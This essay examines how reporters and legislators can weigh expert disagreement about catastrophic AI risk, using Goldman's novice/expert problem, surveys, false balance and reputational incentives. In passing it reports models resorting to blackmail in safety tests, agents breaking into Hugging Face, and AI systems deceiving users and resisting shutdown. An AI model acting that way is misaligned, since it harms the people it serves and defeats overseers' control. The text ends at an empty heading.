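In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and how often they have been right.

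These work well enough for choosing a mechanic, but much less well for deciding who is right about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Arguments and credentials

Novices can't check most of an expert's technical claims, so Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give those too.

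A reporter can follow experts' objections and replies when they concern a particular test, such as the complaint that Anthropic's researchers left the model few other options in the blackmail study. Debates about future systems are harder to follow because they depend on whether today's safety training will work on far more capable models, which nobody can test yet. Both sides have also had years to prepare answers to each other's objections. News stories add to the difficulty by giving each expert one quotation, so readers never learn whether either could answer the other. A reporter could put each expert's best objection to the other and print the replies.

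Credentials are even less help in deciding which expert to believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, names Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio among those who think intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, has long dismissed such fears. That work doesn't show that any of the three can forecast what the technology will do to the world.

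Perhaps a reporter should look for credentials in AI safety specifically, rather than in AI generally. The same survey found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to study it. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate these explanations.

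### How much agreement is worth

Goldman objects to siding with the larger group of experts just because it is larger. A guru's thousand devoted followers would agree with the guru, right or wrong, so their number adds no evidence that the guru is right.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert judges such claims correctly 80 per cent of the time. The expert is then four times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, so after hearing the endorsement a novice should be 80 per cent confident. If a second, equally good expert also endorses it, the novice's new confidence depends on how that expert reached the same view:

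- If the second expert worked independently, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.
- If the second expert always repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.
- If the second expert copies half the time and works independently otherwise, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

In general, the second expert's agreement adds something only if

P(second agrees | first endorses, claim true) > P(second agrees | first endorses, claim false)

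Experts can lack full independence without being anyone's devoted followers. Goldman points out that people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. Safety researchers often go through the same few fellowships and read the same papers, and their sceptical colleagues may also get their doubts from one another. An outsider can't easily measure this influence, but a reporter can ask whether an expert ran a separate experiment, checked someone else's, or simply found the conclusion convincing.

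In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that opinions based on someone else's are always worthless. If a guru's followers chose the guru carefully, for example, their choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable.

### Interests and track records

Goldman cites a finding that 38 per cent of cancer drug studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader of that research has good reason to check who paid for it.

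The same check is less helpful with AI. Many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them, and a reporter who ignored them would lose much of the best evidence. It is also unclear whether their interests lead them to understate or overstate the danger. A company may gain from reassuring its customers, though some critics think warnings are marketing. Safety researchers outside the companies depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and Goldman notes that a research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract money. Still, experts deserve somewhat more trust when they say something that clearly harms their own interests, as when a developer reports that its tests missed a serious fault.

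Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked similarly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need, and the panel's median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was close to the panel's median with more than seven months of the year left.

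Forecasts of extinction can't be scored like this, because there will be only one outcome to check them against, and nobody would be left to check them if that outcome were extinction.

A non-specialist could instead trust people who have forecast other things well, the best of whom researchers call superforecasters. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with answers a few months or years away, such as who would win an election, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

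### What AI researchers expect

A reporter might turn to surveys of many experts if no single one can settle the matter. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent.

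Others were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. The broader question should have had the higher median, or at least an equal one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. But the two groups' answers were similar. In the group with the lower median, 47 per cent gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the other group. People tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when slightly more than half of them answer 10 or above. A headline saying that the fear of losing control was twice as great would exaggerate a difference of four percentage points.

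| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

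The last row, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), shows how much the estimates depend on who attends. Medians also hide the spread within each group. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean answer to the first question to 16.2 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, describes individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9 per cent, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

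Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but because people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer, the 5 per cent looks more like a guess than a finding. The survey does refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, which AI Impacts considers one of its main uses.

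The wording mattered even more for timelines. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, that date was 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 69 years to do every job. Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

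The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about timelines in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the earlier survey's 2047, because the new question excluded physical work and required AI only to beat very good professionals at most tasks. The two surveys also asked different kinds of experts. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report from the same panel, only 63 of the 277 experts who answered were computer scientists, and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

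Even the people who run these surveys can misreport the results. The institute once asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, then presented the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the report after readers objected.

Experts also define "catastrophe" differently. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that a panel of 272 experts had judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that losses of more than $100 billion, a million deaths or severe damage to democracy would each count as catastrophic, so these estimates are not necessarily more alarming than a 5 per cent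 chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a much higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of the world's population.

The MIT panel also disagreed about what to worry about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full study, reports that each expert chose three main concerns from the 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5 per cent.

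### Specialists struggle to rank safety research

Safety researchers might be expected to judge research plans in their own field better than they forecast the end of the world, which is an unfair test of anyone's expertise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected such judgements to test whether AI models could match them, and in the process found how often the researchers agreed with one another.

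Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers from separate pairs preferred the same proposal. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

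Discussion alone did not help much. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68 per cent, only among judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussing them. For the final set of 92 comparisons, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77 per cent of the time. These were the easier cases, and the estimate still implies that specialists would disagree on nearly one in four.

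In recordings of the discussions, 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on other models. In 21 per cent, people gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and in 17 per cent somebody had misread the proposal.

The raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and some proposals fell outside their specialities. They were also judging which research was worth doing, and people can disagree about that while agreeing on what a finished experiment showed. A reporter should therefore not conclude that safety researchers agree about nothing. But one researcher's view that a study is important, or a waste of time, is weak evidence, and another researcher might well say the opposite. It would help to ask how confident a researcher is after hearing the best objection, because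 only that kind of confidence went with much agreement.

### False balance

When experts disagree, many reporters quote one from each side at roughly equal length. This is fair when the sides have comparable evidence, but otherwise it creates false balance, which misleads readers about the evidence even if every quotation is accurate.

In the best-known study of the problem, *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) took a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to it. Scientists had largely agreed that they were, and the UN's climate panel had said so with growing confidence. Yet 53 per cent of the 340 articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that the warming was entirely natural. Another 35 per cent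 mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what the scientists thought. Only 6 per cent mainly promoted doubt, so most of the distortion came from reporters trying to be fair.

Boykoff and Boykoff quote an earlier explanation that balance serves as "a surrogate for validity checks" for reporters who have neither the time nor the expertise to check a claim. Time and expertise are both scarce among reporters who cover AI.

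Their study has a weakness that matters for AI. They also treated the need for immediate, mandatory action on warming as something scientists agreed on, and counted balanced coverage of it as biased. The blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses scientific findings with decisions about how to respond to them. Physics can show that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but not how much a country should pay to emit less of it. Similarly, somebody could accept every result in a system card and still oppose a pause in AI development, and a reporter should cover both sides of that argument fairly.

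The lesson about facts applies only partly to AI. Boykoff and Boykoff could call coverage of global warming biased because they had a scientific consensus to compare it with. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Giving worried and unworried researchers equal space may therefore represent the field fairly on that question.

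A debate between someone who is sure of doom and someone who sees no danger also gets the balance wrong, because it leaves out the typical researcher, who is hopeful and somewhat worried. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but 58 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5 per cent or more.

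### Reporting by weight of evidence

The usual alternative to false balance is reporting by weight of evidence. Reporters tell readers how strong the evidence is for each view and how many experts hold it, without deciding who is right. They can still include a minority view if they identify it as one.

This fits the argument in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that philosophers should give up on Goldman's question. If novices often can't pick the right expert, perhaps they should stop trying. A voter can reasonably remain undecided about AI and extinction, but reporters must still decide whom to call and what to put in the first paragraph.

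Weight of evidence is easiest to apply to one claim at a time. A reporter covering the blackmail tests could state firmly that several companies' models resorted to blackmail, because the researchers published their results and methods. The reporter should be more cautious about whether models would do this in ordinary use. If the story also covers human extinction, the reporter should explain that estimates of the risk are expert guesses, which vary enormously. Covering all three claims with one quotation that "experts are divided" would make them look equally doubtful.

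This method requires somebody to judge how strong the evidence is, and a reporter who can't assess the experts may not be able to do that either. A Reuters Institute paper on trust and knowledge in journalism also discusses where deferring to consensus fails and how much evidence is enough. Majorities are sometimes wrong, and a newsroom that gives little space to unpopular views may bury an accurate warning. Reporters who can't tell how strong the evidence is can at least tell readers whether it comes from an experiment, an incident or an informed guess, rather than writing "experts say" for all three.

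## How fear for one's reputation shapes what gets written

A reporter may think the evidence for a warning is fairly strong but not write that, because it would sound ridiculous in the newsroom. Writers depend on their standing with editors, sources and readers, and seeming foolish or gullible to those people can damage it. This matters more for AI safety than for most subjects, because some of the claims sound like film plots. But frightening stories also attract readers, which gives reporters a reason to publish warnings. Most of the evidence about either influence is testimony from people who work in the press or criticise it, and testimony can't show how common something is.

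### When it pays to back a claim

Suppose a columnist is deciding whether to back a claim, which means arguing in print that it is true. In a simple model of the choice, p is the chance that events will prove the claim right, G is the credit the columnist would then get, and L is the embarrassment if events prove it wrong. On average, backing the claim pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

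p > L ÷ (G + L)

A columnist who expects as much embarrassment for being wrong as credit for being right gains from publishing a claim only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. If the embarrassment would be nine times as large as the credit, the claim must be more than 90 per cent likely, so the columnist would stay quiet about one they thought 80 per cent likely.

Delay can further raise how likely a danger must seem before a columnist will warn about it, because the embarrassment of seeming wrong may come years before the credit for being right. Suppose the columnist warns in 2026 about a danger in 2036, and values credit in ten years at a fifth of credit today. Critics may declare the warning refuted after two quiet years, so the columnist discounts the embarrassment much less than the credit. If both were ten years away, the columnist would discount them equally, and the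 delay would not make a warning less likely.

| | Credit comes at once | Credit comes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment equal to credit | 50% | 83% |
| Embarrassment nine times credit | 90% | 98% |

The columnist is worse off if colleagues laugh on the day the column appears, whether or not it later proves true. The embarrassment is then certain, and a distant reward worth a fifth as much wouldn't make up for it even if that reward were certain too. Someone who correctly warns of human extinction will get no credit because no one will be left to give it, and a warning that prevents a disaster may look like a false alarm.

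A high bar for certainty does little harm when journalists report facts. A newspaper should probably be 90 per cent sure that a company's product works before reporting that it does. But a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is also well worth reporting. People buy smoke alarms even though a fire is much less likely than that. Yet a columnist who predicts the catastrophe has only a 10 per cent chance of being proved right. Writing that the chance is 10 per cent would be accurate, but many readers would still count it as a mistake if nothing happened.

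The model leaves out the harm that silence can do to a reputation. A newspaper that ignores a true story while its rivals cover it looks foolish too. If missing a true story would hurt a columnist's reputation eight times as much as getting it right would help, a columnist who otherwise had to be 90 per cent sure before publishing would need to be only 50 per cent sure. The model also leaves out conscience, and many reporters publish stories because they think the stories are true.

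### Being wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, 1990) showed why sensible people might ignore their own information and copy somebody else. In its model, two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Some managers are good judges and some are poor ones, but nobody knows which are which, not even the managers. Good judges tend to see the same signs, while poor judges are only guessing.

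John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." When one manager decides on an investment before another, the second has a reason to make the same choice. If both invest and lose money, observers may decide that the signs were misleading and would have fooled anyone. If the second manager goes against the first and loses money, observers will suspect poor judgment. The second manager may therefore copy the first even when their own information points the other way. This is called herding: people follow the common view because being wrong with others harms their reputation less than being wrong alone.

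A columnist who expects nine times as much embarrassment from being wrong as credit from being right needs to be at least 90 per cent sure of a claim before publishing it. Being wrong is less embarrassing when others have made the same claim. If the embarrassment drops to equal the credit, the columnist needs to be only 50 per cent sure, although the evidence hasn't changed. Being right alongside others also earns less credit, so the threshold falls only if the embarrassment shrinks by a larger proportion.

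Writers who follow their peers to protect their reputations can end up either dismissing AI risk or repeating warnings about it. While most newsrooms regard extinction by AI as science fiction, a writer can safely dismiss it, because if the dismissal proves wrong, nearly everyone will have made the same mistake. Once the leading outlets take the idea seriously, repeating it becomes the safe choice. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes a change of this kind, in which a "fringe obsession" became what everyone was talking about after Coxon's resignation post drew 159 million views.

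Either herding or news would produce a sudden change like that. OpenAI had published several worried blog posts the weekend before, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Scharfstein and Stein also modeled what managers would do under certain assumptions, and did not measure what reporters do. Their result depends on observers believing that good judges usually agree. Editors may well believe this, since they tend to worry when a rival has a story they don't.

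### The risk of looking gullible

Ridicule of people who take AI risk seriously is easy to find. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the researchers who warned of extinction "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" who got spooked by their own card tricks. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, uses "cultists" for the company leaders and philosophers who talk about such risks. A reporter who treats these people's claims as plausible can expect similar ridicule. These examples show that the risk to a reporter's reputation exists, but not how much it affects what anyone writes.

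Hashim gave the fullest account of this fear's effects in the interview with Filan, recorded during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Filan observed that magazine profiles of people who expected very powerful AI soon were often sympathetic, yet the same ideas seemed to be missing from political coverage. Hashim said this was because many journalists treated the beliefs as "kooky interesting ideas" that other people held. Filan compared this with coverage of Christians who expect the end times. Journalists may profile them, but they don't ask which candidate would bring the second coming sooner.

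Filan was willing to bet that the New York Times had not published a big column in the past month on whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would handle an AI catastrophe better. According to a note in the transcript, such a column appeared a few days later. It shows that the subject could be printed, at least on the opinion pages, though one column doesn't refute the general observation.

Hashim also has a stake in the matter, as a member of Tarbell's staff. And the account supports disbelief as an explanation at least as well as fear of embarrassment. Hashim thought most journalists did not believe the claims, and called their scepticism justified because technologists have often promised to change the world and been wrong. In the model, these journalists have a low p, so they would leave the idea out of their political coverage even if nobody would laugh at them for including it.

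In *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a Tarbell employee complained that many outlets treat talk of artificial general intelligence as marketing hype. A reader replied that doubting rapid progress is a valid opinion, and the employee conceded that the charge of hype was "not baseless". Another reader thought the real problem was that writers gave no reasons, and instead rewrote press releases or expressed "social distaste for Silicon Valley". If that reader is right, concern for reputation partly explains such coverage, because expressing distaste shows colleagues whose side a writer is on without requiring any evidence about AI.

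Reporters also remember times when the press believed too much. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist with a master's degree in computer science, gives some embarrassing examples in an essay republished by Nieman Lab. Forbes, Fortune and Inc. put Elizabeth Holmes on their covers before the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2015 that the blood-testing technology of her company, Theranos, did not work. Fortune and Forbes also put Sam Bankman-Fried on their covers before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. The Journal's Theranos reporting also showed other reporters how much credit they could earn by doubting a founder.

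The obvious lesson of Theranos is to distrust founders who describe their products as more powerful than anyone has shown. A founder who warns that AI could end civilisation is also describing a very powerful product, so a reporter who remembers Holmes may distrust the warning too. FTX adds a more specific reason for suspicion, because Bankman-Fried was one of the biggest funders of groups concerned about extinction by AI. He also supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how money and effort can do the most good, and Jarvis introduces it to readers as the movement Bankman-Fried made infamous. His fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it makes associating with people who worry about AI riskier for a reporter's reputation.

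It is harder to show that these scandals changed what reporters write. Lee agrees that coverage of technology companies has become more negative, but offers a more ordinary explanation. Google, Facebook and Uber are no longer start-ups that need introducing, so reporters cover them like oil and drug companies, mainly when they do something wrong.

Lee's career suggests that the penalty for credulity may be small. An early Vox feature by Lee argued that internet-connected household devices would greatly improve people's lives. Lee now thinks the article overstated its case, but still went on to work for Ars Technica and start a newsletter. Similar mistakes have probably done little harm to many reporters' careers, because readers soon forget a gadget that disappointed them. Theranos was different because patients had relied on its tests.

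### Alarm brings readers

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, gives examples of alarming stories that were popular. A Microsoft executive said that a story about a reporter's unsettling conversation with the company's Bing chatbot was among the most read in the history of the New York Times. Ian Hogarth said that an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most read on the Financial Times website that day. Steve Rose of The Guardian said that an article on the worst AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best scenarios.

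Only The Guardian's figure compares two articles, and the frightening one had a headline about everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The other two figures come from successes that somebody remembered, and people seldom mention alarming articles that flopped. Weiss-Blatt also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 that found 13 per cent were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The analysis measured what newspapers printed rather than what people wanted to read, and some of the other 87 per cent may have been neutral.

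Lee, a journalist himself, describes the same pull. In December 2023 Waymo reported that its driverless cars had covered more than 7 million miles, with 75 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Another reporter told Lee that he would write "something short that no one will want to read", and Lee's own article attracted little attention. But crashes involving self-driving cars get wide coverage even when the car was not at fault.

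The press can be both too embarrassed to take AI risk seriously and too eager to print claims about it, because a reporter can publish a claim without backing it. A reporter who writes that a researcher said AI may kill everyone takes much less risk with their reputation than a columnist who argues it. If the claim proves wrong, the researcher was the one who made it, and the story attracts readers either way.

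In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned the company's board about a discovery that they said could "threaten humanity". The discovery was Q*, a system that could solve grade-school maths problems. Lee complains that Reuters didn't give readers enough context to tell whether this was a breakthrough, and didn't mention research OpenAI had already published on solving such problems in small steps. Ed Zitron, in *Sincerity Wins The War*, calls this kind of article "guy said thing". His example is the coverage of an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Many outlets repeated the figure without asking where it came from.

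Sympathetic magazine profiles may work the same way. They let a magazine report an alarming idea as something the person profiled believes.

### Who gains from talk of doom

Critics of alarming AI coverage agree that the press repeats too many alarming claims, but disagree about whom this helps. Bode thinks it helps AI companies by exaggerating what their software can do, preparing the way for laws that protect them from competitors, and distancing executives from their own bad decisions. Bode adds that it lets news outlets chase clicks "without actually challenging wealth and power". Jarvis thinks that company leaders give words such as "safety" a private meaning, and that credulous journalists adopt them. In an earlier essay, Jarvis accused the news media of treating the heads of AI companies as experts and even intellectuals. Downes (2026), in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, found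 that essay overstated and crude but "not wrong".

Weiss-Blatt instead traces the warnings to effective altruists and to the rationalists, an overlapping community that grew up around online writing about reasoning and AI. Weiss-Blatt says they want to pause or stop the companies' work. Reporters should therefore tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. This is good advice, and it applies equally to people who say AI is safe.

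Critics on both the left and the right say that talk of danger serves the industry. Bonilla, writing for a conservative media-criticism site, accuses the networks of helping AI companies get rules that suit them (*ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, 2026). Richard Seymour, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks the companies are hyping panic to cover for slowing growth, according to Griffing (*‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, 2026).

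### The marketing argument at its strongest

The best version of the argument that AI companies' warnings are marketing, unlike most, does not require the companies to be lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks can be real and the people warning about them sincere. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars. To justify such prices, they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and saying that it could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful. Customers may also reason that a technology capable of that can handle routine office work. A sincere warning therefore helps to sell the product, "intentional or not", and newspapers that print it give the companies free advertising.

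Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many people with nothing to sell are worried too. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues drew answers from 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to get more priority. Alexander is a prominent rationalist, and Weiss-Blatt would want a reporter to say so, but the survey figures don't depend on who quotes them. They show that concern is common outside the companies. Supporting Alexander's claim that it is as strong there as inside them would require separate figures for company staff.

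Alexander also points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. A wish to raise share prices can't explain those early warnings. The warnings and the companies may both come from the belief that AI will become immensely powerful, which is a reason to fear it and also a reason to start a company that builds it.

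Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, but staff must stay six before they own any of the shares promised to them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Coxon as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a previous employer, which could be a motive if alarm raises the value of the whole industry. But someone who wanted to profit from AI shares could have stayed two more months and owned shares in both companies. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares first.

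Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon meant the warning, but not that it was right. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, handles this distinction better than most of the coverage did. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but accepts Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, as a witness to what people there think. Marcus complains that the media rarely separates what Coxon was in a position to know from speculation. Bode, by contrast, dismisses Coxon as having spent four months at Anthropic and leaves out the longer period at OpenAI.

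None of this refutes Serazio's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Alexander calls the marketing stories "clearly false". That is fair to the stories that involve a plot, but an honest warning can still help sell a product. The argument is much weaker as an account of what customers want. Amodei's estimate about office jobs does sound like a sales pitch, because an employer might well pay for software that can do the work of half its junior staff. But a warning that the software may escape its makers' control describes a defect. A bank choosing an AI agent wants one that is powerful and obedient, so news that a model blackmailed somebody in a test is a reason to hesitate. Such news may bother investors less, so the pitch could still work on them.

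The argument that warnings about AI are marketing also fits some of the people who warn much better than others. It fits Eliezer Yudkowsky poorly. Jarvis calls him the "primary prophet" of doom, but also explains that he wants all AI development stopped until people are ready for it.

The accusation that AI safety warnings are marketing may itself serve commercial interests. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups who oppose regulation have promoted the story that safety warnings are a corporate influence campaign. If so, a reporter who dismisses warnings to avoid helping the industry could be helping another part of it. Newton, who had to tell readers about a fiancé at Anthropic, accepts that AI companies are flawed messengers and can reasonably be accused of marketing, but thinks their warnings deserve serious attention.

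### Finding out which pull is stronger

Fear of embarrassment probably matters most in columns and analysis, where writers speak for themselves, while the wish to attract readers probably matters most in headlines and quick news stories, where writers can quote someone else. The examples fit this pattern, but critics chose many of them to make a point, so they don't prove it.

Article counts don't show whether fear for one's reputation keeps existential risk out of the news. Allaham and colleagues found the subject in about 3 per cent of AI articles up to October 2024, but editors could have left it out of the rest because they feared looking foolish, thought the danger was imaginary, or had no new event to report.

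An anonymous survey could show whether fear or disbelief keeps reporters from writing about AI catastrophe. It would ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is, how likely they think their colleagues would say it is, and whether they would argue for their own figure under their own name. If many reporters privately said 10 per cent, thought their colleagues would say 1 per cent, and refused to write about it, fear of ridicule would be the likely cause. If most privately said 1 per cent, Hashim's simpler explanation, disbelief, would be right. Better evidence might then change their coverage, but reassurance about their reputations would not.

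Newsrooms could run their own A/B tests to measure how much alarm attracts readers. In an A/B test, a website shows different versions of the same page to different readers and compares the results. Lee notes that the New York Times already uses this method. An editor could run one article about a safety test under a calm headline and an alarming one, count the clicks on each, and repeat this with enough articles to rule out chance. The editor could also check how many people finished the article, since a headline may not be worth much if the readers it brings in leave after one paragraph.

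Researchers could also record who makes each alarming claim, to test whether reporters print such claims without endorsing them. If fear of embarrassment is strong, reporters should quote most of these claims or attribute them to someone else, even in outlets that run many of them. If reporters are influenced only by the wish for readers, they should make the claims in their own voice about as often as they make other predictions.

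L, the embarrassment, is the hardest quantity to measure. Researchers could follow the careers of reporters who enthusiastically covered Theranos or FTX and compare them with similar reporters who did not. They would also need to follow reporters who dismissed something that turned out to be true, such as early warnings of a pandemic or a financial crash. If the believers lost more work and status than the dismissers, reporters would have a sound professional reason to doubt every unusual warning, including the accurate ones.

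## What lawmakers know, and what it costs them to speak

A columnist who backs a foolish claim may lose some standing with colleagues, but a politician who does so can lose an election. Politicians also tend to have even less time than columnists to check such claims.

### What British parliamentarians knew

The most detailed account of what legislators know about AI safety comes from ControlAI, which campaigns to stop anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Since late 2024 its staff have met British parliamentarians, usually for 45 minutes, to explain the danger and ask for their public support. García Martínez (2025) estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85 per cent of these parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for simple tasks, such as getting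 help with a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

Members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly help constituents. Some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. With so few people, an MP's office will help a constituent who is about to be evicted before it reads a system card.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez also describes two mistaken beliefs. Some people assumed an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme, although a chess program can set a trap without being either. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. Both mistakes could lead to bad policy. A legislator who thinks scheming requires consciousness may wait for evidence of consciousness before worrying.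 One who thinks an engineer wrote the deceptive behaviour may expect a company to delete it when ordered to.

One parliamentarian said a company's board would stop an AI project that posed unacceptable risks, because "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez treats this as an assumption to challenge. One person's remark doesn't show what other parliamentarians think. The belief is also about companies, so a lesson in machine learning wouldn't correct it.

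By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and the rest to staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample, the Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. These are a campaign group's own figures, and they cover only people who agreed to meet it. Nobody tested what the parliamentarians knew, and the description "somewhat familiar" came from someone who was trying to persuade them.

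It is hard to tell whether the parliamentarians who accepted a briefing knew more about AI than their colleagues or less. García Martínez at first sought out those with an interest in AI, who probably knew more, but members who already understood the subject had less reason to accept a basic briefing. The bias is much clearer in the number who went on to support the campaign, which probably overstates support among parliamentarians as a whole, because people who think AI risk is nonsense can decline the meeting.

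### What American offices knew

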